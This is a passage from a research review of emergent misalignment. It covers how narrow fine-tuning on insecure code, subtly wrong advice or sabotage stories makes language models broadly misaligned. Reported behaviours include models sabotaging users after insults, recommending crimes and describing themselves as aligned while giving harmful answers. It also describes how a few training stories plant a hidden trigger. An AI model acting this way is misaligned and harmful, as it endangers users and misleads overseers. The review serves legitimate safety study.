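The educational condition is the most informative about intent. The insecure and educational datasets contain the same answers, so both models practise writing the same security holes with the same level of skill. But the answers imply different things about whoever wrote them. Someone who slips a hole into code for an unsuspecting user is betraying them, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is helping. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's perceived intent, and not just the content of its answers, causes the broader change. In conference slides for the original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the dataset "must latently encode malicious intent".

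The comparison is imperfect because changing the request changes the text before the code as well as the implied intent. The educational model may have learned to write insecure code only when a user asks for it, which would leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged regardless of what it had inferred about motives. Later retests have also made this control look less reassuring.

Another dataset consists of number sequences, which leave little room for incompetence. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. The examples often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A model trained on them gave misaligned answers to the open questions, mainly when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on sequences that GPT-4o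 had produced with a helpful instruction, or with none, gave almost no misaligned answers. The first model must therefore have picked up something other than incompetence, though possibly only the unpleasant associations of the numbers.

The label attached to the speaker also matters. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. When the chat format labelled the model's turns "Assistant", training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 58% of the time, against 2.6% for secure code. When the label was "User_2", the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. This may be because an assistant that plants holes in its users' programs is more suspicious than an anonymous user who writes insecure code. The researchers advise caution about the absolute rates for base models, since it can be hard to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code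 when the answer is written as a program.

### Stories about somebody else

In the coding experiments, the assistant itself gives the bad answers during training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines what happens when a human character in a story behaves badly instead. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on synthetic stories of roughly 500 to 1,000 words. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it.

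In the first experiment's stories, one person helps another with an everyday matter such as planning a trip. In most of them, both characters stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The helper was giving good advice just before the insult, so incompetence can't explain the change.

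The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 in ordinary conversations about twelve new situations. A second language model played the user, who either stayed polite or insulted the assistant midway. Each model took part in 720 conversations of each kind, and the researchers trained four copies on each set of stories.

| Training stories | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
|---|---|---|
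| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless and 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

The rate was even higher when a third of the stories contained sabotage. In one conversation, the assistant first gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. After an insult, it recommended bypassing the breaker, which defeats a safety device.

The model had learned a motive and the cue that triggers it. It hadn't become a worse adviser in general, because polite users still received harmless advice. The small number of examples is striking, because Betley and colleagues cite a finding that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. The cue probably explains much of the difference. A story in which nobody insults the helper doesn't show how the helper would react to an insult, so the harmless stories don't contradict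 the sabotage.

Results for Kimi-K2.6 followed the same pattern but were harder to interpret, because the model often gave harmful advice after an insult even without any sabotage stories. The researchers read some of the conversations, and the model seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and give in. The advice is just as dangerous to a user who follows it, but giving in is a different fault from retaliating. To reduce this problem, the researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with a fixed set of user messages and found a similar pattern of sabotage.

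### A preference shown only in body language

The second experiment in *Story Imprinting* varies what a character likes while keeping their skill constant. The researchers generated conversations in which a helper assists with spreadsheets or gives someone emotional support, then had another model turn them into stories by adding narration. In one version, the helper's fingers settle happily on the keyboard when someone mentions a spreadsheet. In another, the fingers stop as if the air had thickened. The helper gives good advice in both versions and never mentions liking or disliking the task. Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narration stated a preference outright.

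The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each type and then asked it to choose between pairs of tasks. Some choices were between spreadsheets and emotional support, as in the stories. Others were between logic puzzles and comforting books or films, neither of which had appeared in training.

| Training stories | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic over comforting media |
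|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The advice is equally competent in every condition, so a model that learned only from what the helper did would show no difference between conditions. The model apparently learned from descriptions of the characters' posture what they wanted, and then stated that preference, which no character had done. The result held for GPT-4.1 and for another pair of subjects, Latin and botany.

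The model may only have learned to associate spreadsheets with a pleasant or unpleasant mood, without attributing a wish to anybody. The logic puzzle results are some evidence against this, at least for the stories in which the helper liked spreadsheets. Dislike carried over to logic puzzles much less, reducing how often the model chose them only from 36% to 32%. The test also measures only which task the model says it would choose, not whether a model that prefers emotional support would put less effort into a spreadsheet.

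### Whose aims does the assistant copy?

Under behaviour cloning, each demonstrator influences the model in proportion to how much data they supply. But stories about different types of character had much less equal effects when researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful, polite characters and 4,000 about another type. Each type had a harmless quirk. When told not to do something, one type would start talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers swapped the quirks in a second dataset, in case one was easier to learn.

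When the other characters were dismissive and unhelpful, the model showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the others' quirk in about 10%. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the other characters were polite people asking for help. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it favoured the dismissive characters' quirk. The model had evidently learned both quirks and linked each to a kind of person.

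The researchers then used this effect to find out which people the assistant resembles. They wrote stories whose helpers had a university mug or sweatshirt, and changed only the name of the university. Quirks of characters from elite universities appeared in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for characters from less prestigious ones.

The characters' opinions also carried over to the model. Some stories contained a debate about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers when the elite characters argued for them, 21.1% when the elite characters argued for people alive today, and 27.5% when universities were assigned at random. Most of the shift from the random baseline therefore came from the stories where elite characters argued for future generations. In a second test, where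 the model chose between charities, most of the shift came from the stories where they argued for people alive today.

Perhaps the assistant resembles graduates of elite universities because it is an expert on so many subjects, or perhaps models give more weight to prestigious people. The researchers doubt the second explanation because an earlier study found that a source's credibility had little effect on whether fine-tuned models adopted its claims. In either case, to predict which aims a model will pick up, a developer needs to consider how much each demonstrator resembles the assistant as well as how much they wrote.

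### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer the most developed explanation of why a narrow set of examples can change a model's apparent aims. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, the question is "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

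Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation, as it did for the walkers passing the donut shop:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the assistant could be one of three programmers. It answers a user's ordinary request with code that has a security hole.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of writing a hole unasked | Probability after one hole | Probability after three holes |
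|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning and careful | 90% | 2% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Well-meaning and careless | 9% | 30% | 51% | 32% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 15% | 68% |

After one example with a security hole, carelessness is the best explanation. But a careless programmer gets most requests right, so malice soon becomes more likely if every example has a hole. After ten such examples, the malicious character has a probability above 99.9%. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, all three characters would supply it about equally often. The probabilities would stay at 90%, 9% and 1% however many examples there were, which matches the result for the educational data.

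A fourth programmer, who means well but has never heard of any of these attacks, would change this calculation. This programmer would write a security hole every time, as the malicious one does. More examples could never separate the two, so the model's choice between them would depend on how common it assumed each type was at the start. The language model is now in the observer's position, trying to tell a mistake from a different goal. Its assumptions come from pretraining, where it has read about both ignorant and malicious people. Researchers have separately tested whether subtle and obvious errors affect the outcome differently.

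Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but other results are consistent with the same explanation. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, which then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. They also cite research on GPT-4o that found an internal feature that becomes more active after training on bad examples. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it raises or lowers the amount of misaligned behaviour. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on a type of character the model had already learned.

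*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides evidence that emergent misalignment goes deeper than ordinary role-play. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as characters from other periods, and separately trained it on data that causes emergent misalignment. They measured how far the model's internal representation of certain false statements moved towards its representation of true ones. After role-play training, the representation of falsehoods that people of the character's era believed moved by 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time. In the misaligned model, the representation of falsehoods associated with historical evils moved by 0.28, and the model defended them 56% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of statements differ. It also concerns what the model treats as true, which isn't quite the same as what it aims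 for.

The persona selection model separates a character's intentions from the ability of the language model that simulates it. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Marks and colleagues interpret many odd mistakes by AI assistants as the second kind, caused by the limits of the underlying model. They expect the assistant's intentions to be human-like, but the model's ability limits how well the assistant can act on them. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

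### Similarity between prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of personas obscures a simpler pattern. In their account, misalignment spreads from the training examples to whatever resembles them. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured how far each lay from the training prompts. The measurement used the original model's internal activations, before any harmful training:

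distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the activation for the question, c is the average activation for the training prompts, and the cosine is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 means one always falls as the other rises. Before the harmful training, it was −0.07. The researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation, and both choices tend to make the relationship look stronger.

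The format of the training data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues compared datasets with the same content in different formats, the code versions caused less misalignment than those written as chat or requests for advice. Changing the format cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. An account based only on what the examples imply about the speaker's motives wouldn't obviously predict this.

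The fine-tuned models also behaved differently from models instructed to be evil. On a wider set of questions, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. For the same models given an evil system prompt instead of the fine-tuning, the average was −0.08, with a range from −0.66 to +0.69. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a complete switch to an evil character. This is evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, but it is less of a problem for a version in which training makes a malicious character more likely in some contexts than in others.

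The similarity of test questions to the training prompts explains where misalignment appears better than it explains why. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets contain the same 6,000 prompts, so any test question is equally similar to both sets of prompts. Only the insecure dataset made the model misaligned, so the cause must be in the answers. Similarity is a more plausible alternative explanation for the educational data, because requests for insecure code may be less like everyday questions than ordinary coding requests are.

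Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity in how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often each gave unsafe advice on others. The rates followed

z(new subject) ≈ a + b × z(training subject)

where z is the probit, a standard transformation that stretches out differences between rates near 0% and 100%. The line was much the same across different models. For training on medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself advice, it accounted for 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median of 67% across the unsafe tests.

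Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, mostly moved a model along the line, so it gave less unsafe advice elsewhere only because it had learned less of it. By contrast, training only the last three layers lowered the slope b to 0.37 in the medical example, compared with 0.63 when only the first three were trained. Flattery spread more completely than unsafe advice, occurring at nearly the same rate in new subjects as in the training subject. The regularity is useful for prediction, but it would hold whether the model had adopted a character or merely extended a pattern.

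### Lost restraint

Fine-tuning may also undo some earlier training. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that training on insecure code damages the controls that developers build into a chatbot, so that it behaves more like the raw text predictor underneath. Repeating the original GPT-4o experiment produced a model whose answers were more talkative and human, and not always sinister. Its answer about what it would do as ruler of the world included making kindness mandatory. When a Muslim user asked about God, it answered as though it were also Muslim. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of several prompts and used the original GPT-4o to rate how human they seemed. The fine-tuned model's answers were rated far more human than the original's.

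By the post's own account, the explanation leaves gaps. Training on secure code also made the model less coherent, but didn't make it misaligned. It is also unclear why damaged controls would matter more when the model answers in a programming format, or why sequences of sinister numbers would damage them. Owain Evans, a researcher on the original study, replied that the insecure model should be compared with the secure and educational ones. A commenter quotes the study's statement that the educational model "shows no misalignment in our main evaluations", although it was trained on the same code as the insecure model.

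Losing the restraint learned in assistant training can't be the whole explanation for the misalignment. Base models never had that restraint, yet training one on insecure code made it misaligned, while training on secure code hardly did.

Forgetting earlier safety training may still be part of the cause of broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions. One dataset used the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other used the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Most people who write popular chemistry answers presumably want to help, so forgetting explains the effect of the upvoted set more naturally than malicious intent does.

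Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.3 between the harmlessness scores of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. This overlap is too weak to suggest that fine-tuning simply uncovered the pretrained model, since both models should then do badly on the same questions.

### Patterns without a new persona

*Story Imprinting* expresses doubt that its own results fit the persona selection model. A story about two people planning a trip isn't direct evidence about what the assistant is like, since the assistant only wrote it. Many of the quirks were also arbitrary. No familiar type of character brings up bees on hearing the word "don't", whereas a person who inserts security holes may well be malicious in other ways.

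They suggest that the model matches patterns in its internal state. Let L be that state just after the trigger, such as an insult, and let B be the behaviour that follows. Training on the stories teaches the model to go from L to B. If an insult in an ordinary chat puts the model into a similar enough state, B follows there too:

L(story) → B leads to L(chat) → B, if L(story) and L(chat) are similar

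The experiments give some idea of what counts as similar. A character's helpfulness before the trigger matters a great deal, but whether the character is a human or an AI seems to matter much less. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters weren't significantly more influential than stories about people. The researchers don't say how to calculate similarity, so their account describes results better than it predicts new ones.

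The two explanations overlap, because the internal state has to include some representation of what the character is like. The main difference is that if training has changed how the model represents the assistant's character, a new trait should come with related ones, whereas if the model has learned to link a situation to a response, that response may be all that carries over. The bees fit the second explanation better. The spreadsheet stories fit the first somewhat better, because a model trained on characters who seemed to like spreadsheets also became keener on logic puzzles, though none of the stories were about them.

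## Do models treat honest mistakes differently from deliberate harm?

A wrong answer in the training data could come from someone who slipped, didn't know the answer, was joking or wanted to mislead. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Their errors may be hard to tell apart, but these different kinds of people should behave differently on unrelated questions.

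| Author of the wrong answer | Other factual questions | "I need money, and quick" |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Mostly right, with scattered slips | Ordinary suggestions |
| Ignorant | Wrong in neighbouring subjects, right elsewhere | Ordinary suggestions |
| Sarcastic | Absurd answers | Joke schemes |
| Malicious | Wrong where it would hurt someone | Crimes, or ways to lose money |

In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice answered a question about money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A mechanic who gave bad advice out of ignorance wouldn't suggest those things, but a criminal or someone joking might.

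As with the three programmers earlier, an unbroken run of errors points to intent, unless the errors all come from the same misconception. Even someone who guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter right, so the chance of missing 20 in a row is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Many experiments on emergent misalignment use data in which every answer is wrong, which suggests intent even if each error looks innocent alone.

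### Obvious and subtle errors

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna. The subtly wrong one recommends taking aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which sounds better informed but could make the bleeding worse.

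The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 open questions. Their misalignment score is the percentage of answers that another model judged to show malicious intent or to promote illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers caused no broad misalignment, but training on wrong answers caused it to a similar degree in every subject, and more than training on insecure code did. Subtle errors led to slightly higher scores than obvious ones. That gap may come partly from the scoring, because the researchers replaced absurd or satirical answers with new samples, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such answers.

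GPT-4o wrote both sets of errors on request, so neither represents honest mistakes. A subtle error may look more like ignorance, but a skilled saboteur would also write one. The comparison therefore varies how noticeable the errors are, not what the author wanted. The score also reflects more than intent, since over a third of the 44 questions concern health or dangerous activities, where someone who meant well could still give destructive advice.

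Wang and colleagues also repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned, so lost safety training is unlikely to explain these results. They then used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. This training had no demonstrator whose malice the model could have copied, but the model still became misaligned in many subjects, and its written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" character.

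### Toxic and sarcastic characters

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Several resemble characters or tones of voice, including the toxic persona feature that Marks and colleagues cite.

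| Feature | Text that activates it | Training data that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters | All the datasets that caused broad misalignment |
| Sarcasm and satire, sarcasm in fiction | Mocking speech, comic characters | Mainly obviously wrong answers |
| Understatement | Stories that play down what happens | Mainly subtly wrong answers |

The models' behaviour partly matched these features. Those trained on obvious errors were more likely to recommend illegal acts and give absurd answers. Strengthening the toxic feature in the original GPT-4o made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors. Strengthening the sarcasm and satire feature did produce factual errors, so a model can become inaccurate by adopting a sarcastic manner, without losing knowledge.

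No feature on the list represents an ignorant or careless character. GPT-4o may still have such a feature, because the researchers chose features for their effect on misalignment, and one representing an honest but ignorant character would have little effect.

They also tested why training would favour the toxic character. Strengthening its feature in the original model lowered the training loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. In terms of the persona selection model, the toxic character makes the wrong answers more probable. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a feature for ignorance, which would show whether honest mistakes explain the data equally well.

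### Mistakes that people really made

Codex learned to continue buggy code with more bugs after training on public code, where most bugs were presumably honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether errors like these also cause broad misalignment. One dataset contained 6,000 functions with security holes from public repositories, and another contained 5,039 poor answers to maths questions. They compared these with secure functions and good answers, also written by people.

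GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on some of the human data, but only when it had also become incoherent. Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they were trained on. The flawed datasets were only slightly, and not consistently, worse than the sound ones. None of them activated the toxic feature much. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell, which suggests that unfamiliar writing caused much of both problems.

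The version of GPT-4o without safety training behaved differently. It already scored 7% for misalignment, and training on harmless human data as much as tripled that score while the model stayed coherent. Most of the harmful answers were of the kinds it had given before this training.

These results are encouraging for anyone who trains on honest mistakes, but they don't isolate the effect of motive, because the human and synthetic errors also differ in style and severity. Models could also become incoherent within five to ten training steps. At the study's usual 64 examples per step, a model stopped after ten steps would have seen 640 examples, far fewer than the 6,000 synthetic errors used to train other models. The experiment with people's chemistry answers, described earlier, did produce broad misalignment, even with the most upvoted answers.

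### Task skill and harmful aims

Errors in training data could make a model less skilled, more harmful or both. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured skill and harmfulness separately. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. The remaining answers were obviously wrong in some runs and subtly wrong in others, except in coding, where all the errors were obvious.

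To measure skill, another model graded answers to 100 questions in the same subject. To measure harmful aims, a judge rated answers to unrelated questions from 1 (good) to 5 (evil), and scores of 4 or 5 counted as evil. The table gives the results for obvious errors, where "bad" means the judge graded an answer poor or dangerous.

| Correct training answers | Code: bad | Code: evil | Finance: bad | Finance: evil | Law: bad | Law: evil |
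|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 0% | 85% | 22.5% | 90% | 29.7% |
| 25% | 29% | 0% | 58% | 9.5% | 41% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Skill and alignment don't decline together. In coding, skill fell steeply while the evil rate stayed at zero. In finance and law, skill and alignment both got worse, but skill declined first. The health results are inconclusive because the published misalignment figures for health are identical to those for finance, presumably by mistake.

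The type of error can also move the two measures in opposite directions. When 90% of the finance training answers were wrong, switching from obvious to subtle errors cut the model's bad answers from 85% to 67% but raised its evil rate from 22.5% to 38.9%. In law, bad answers fell from 90% to 85% while evil ones rose from 29.7% to 46.5%. Subtler errors thus left the model more skilled and more harmful, as one would expect if such errors are evidence of a competent saboteur. But when 75% of the training answers were wrong, subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones on both measures.

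Ouyang and colleagues' 0% scores may hide some misalignment because they tested at temperature zero, where a model that would normally give an evil answer a fifth of the time could easily score 0%. This may explain why they found no misalignment from code, whereas Wang and colleagues found some when 75% of the code was insecure. When Wang and colleagues used health data, 25% bad examples were enough to produce misaligned answers, and the toxic feature was already more active at 5%, before any such answers appeared.

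The two scales also overlap. The skill grades include "dangerous", and the moral test answers that Ouyang and colleagues print include advice to pour water on burning oil, which someone who knew nothing about fires might give in good faith. Even with 90% correct finance data, excellent answers fell from 89 in 100 to about 16. The researchers did not train a model on entirely correct answers, so it is unclear whether the errors or the fine-tuning itself caused the drop.

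### Errors the model recognises

Repeating a falsehood is a lie if the speaker knows it is false, and otherwise a mistake. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar distinction matters when training a model. They asked Qwen3.6-27B for wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, had it make them more wrong over three rounds of rewriting, and sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. In one series, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, then in London, then afloat in the Gulf of Mexico.

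After training on the mildest maths errors, 4% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, more than 60% were. General ability hardly changed. The models wrote wrong answers when answering freely, but still gave the correct options a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. They had apparently learned to state falsehoods without fully believing them.

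This effect can occur without harmful training content. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on either wrong trivia answers, which hurt nobody, or insecure code. The models trained on trivia scored an average of 0.71 on a normalised harmfulness scale, compared with 0.39 for those trained on code.

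Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained Qwen separately on each of 12 false facts, using two methods. In the first, they told the model writing the training answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the second, they described to that model a world in which the falsehood was true and what had followed from it. They deleted these instructions before training. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within each method, models that still represented the true fact internally tended to be more misaligned. Excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto, the correlation was 0.96 for the first method and 0.80 for the second.

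So a model seems to respond differently to falsehoods it comes to believe and falsehoods it merely repeats. But this difference depends on the model's beliefs, not the demonstrator's. If a sincere but badly informed person writes the training answers, a well-informed model may respond to them much as it would to lies. Honest mistakes could then become riskier as models become better informed than the people they copy. The human-data results from Wang and colleagues count against this, but those datasets weren't chosen for errors that GPT-4o could recognise.

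Studies also appear to conflict over whether blatant errors are worse. Wang and colleagues found them slightly less harmful than subtle ones, but GPT-4o had written both kinds on request and probably knew that both were wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how strongly the model disbelieved its training answers, which may matter more than how obviously wrong the answers look. However, their two datasets for each fact differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to tell them apart, so belief may not be the only relevant difference.

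### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

A model that had learned to be incompetent but well-meaning might give harmful advice and still describe itself as good. In April 2026, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko reported in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some models do this. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets, tested it on 350 questions, and asked it whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better.

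| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The researchers call the models in the first row "coherent" and the others "inverted". A replication on Llama 3.1 70B found the same split, though it was less sharp.

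Another test counts against explaining the inverted pattern as incompetence. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model its own answer beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14%. An adviser who mistakenly thought the advice was good would have no reason to disown it. The harmful answers also included stereotypes and discrimination, which are hard to explain as technical mistakes.

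Both results would fit a malicious model that hides its malice. But the inverted models didn't consistently claim to be innocent. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, they rated themselves 0.28–0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A simpler explanation is that training changed their answers more than their self-descriptions. In preliminary measurements, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, so one can change without the other. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a related explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep any character consistent. It found that answers to the same question under the same persona varied more after such training.

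The motive implied by the data doesn't obviously explain the split either. Training on bad medical advice produced a coherent model and training on bad legal advice produced an inverted one, although an honest but ignorant adviser could have given both kinds of advice. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the datasets causes the difference. For developers, this means that a model's favorable description of itself is weak evidence of good intent.

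### The same errors with a different stated cause

Few experiments keep the errors fixed and change only the reason for them. The insecure and educational coding datasets come closest, since they contain the same code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how much the first training step on each dataset would raise the probability that Qwen2.5-14B gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The increase was larger for the insecure version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the increase that both versions shared. Ordinary chat data produced a larger increase than either version.

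The small difference didn't show up in behaviour. After 375 steps, 1.8–5.2% of the insecure models' answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the educational models. A stronger model might respond more to the implied motive, as GPT-4o did. But neither dataset contains honest mistakes.

No published experiment appears to present identical errors as the result of ignorance in one condition and sabotage in another. A suitable design would add a short note about the author to each training answer, stating one of four causes and one of two skill levels.

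| Cause of the errors | Skilled author | Unskilled author |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | An expert who never studied this topic | A beginner who never studied it |
| Haste | An expert with two minutes to spare | A beginner with two minutes to spare |
| Sabotage | An expert who wants the reader to fail | A beginner who wants the reader to fail |
| Not stated | An expert | A beginner |

All eight datasets would contain the same wrong answers. Each would also include the same larger number of correct answers, because a dataset of only errors already suggests intent. To make the skill level credible, the correct answers could be thorough in one column and clumsy in the other. Reusing the same errors matters because the choice of bad examples can greatly affect the result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that one selection of 5% of a bad-advice dataset led to a misalignment rate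 of 20%, while another led to as much as 60%.

If the note comes before the answer, the model may learn to make errors only when it sees the note, so researchers should test each model with every note and with none. If the note comes after the answer, it can't affect how a standard language model predicts the answer, because such models read from left to right. For the note to have any effect, the loss would have to include it, which teaches the model to state the cause outright.

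The tests should keep three things apart:

- Skill: accuracy on new questions in the same subject and in unrelated ones.
- Retained knowledge: whether the model still prefers the right option in multiple-choice tests.
- Harmful aims: choices that ignorance can't excuse, such as whether to deceive a user for its own gain. Advice about burning oil wouldn't qualify.

About 600 independent answers per condition would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% misalignment rate from a 5% rate. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, and training runs vary, so the number needed would be higher. Nadaf collected 400 answers per condition on eight questions.

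| If the model responds to | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The errors alone | The stated cause makes no difference |
| The author's stated motive | Harmful aims appear mainly with sabotage, while ignorance lowers accuracy in related subjects |
| Conflict with its own knowledge | Harmful aims appear with every cause, but mainly for errors the model recognises |

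## Do annotators' labels carry their values or their mistakes?

A preference label in RLHF is also a demonstration, in this case of judgement, and it is ambiguous in the same way. An annotator who picks the version of the bank's message check that is missing a line may have overlooked the omission, clicked without reading, or noticed the omission and preferred the shorter program anyway.

One advantage of annotation over a single demonstrator's record is that many people judge similar material. Comparing their labels shows who disagrees with whom, but not who is right or whether the question has a right answer.

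### What annotators are for

Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends on the annotator's job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three possible jobs, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own ratings as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

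When labels serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word in a song offensive. When labels carry authority, annotators decide the matter because they represent the public, much as a small legislature would. For example, they might decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy.

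| Annotators' job | Should expertise count? | Should representativeness count? | What an unusual label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Only skill at judging as the designers would | No | An error, if the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Yes | No, though varied experience helps to spot harms | Probably an error, unless this annotator knows more |
| Evidence about a community's views | Not necessarily | Yes | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
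| Authority | No | Yes, ideally through random selection | A valid vote |

A common quality check is to drop annotators who often disagree with the rest. This makes sense for drug doses but defeats the purpose of a survey of community views. Two people with the same values and equal skill could also disagree because unclear instructions led them to understand the job differently. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", criteria that don't specify whose standards to apply: the company's, their own or the public's. The paper recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with a suitable group of annotators for each.

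This settles what developers should do with a label once they know its cause, but it doesn't help them find the cause, since a member of a representative panel can also click the wrong button.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual annotators' labels in two datasets of paired answers. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, often several for one pair.

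| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

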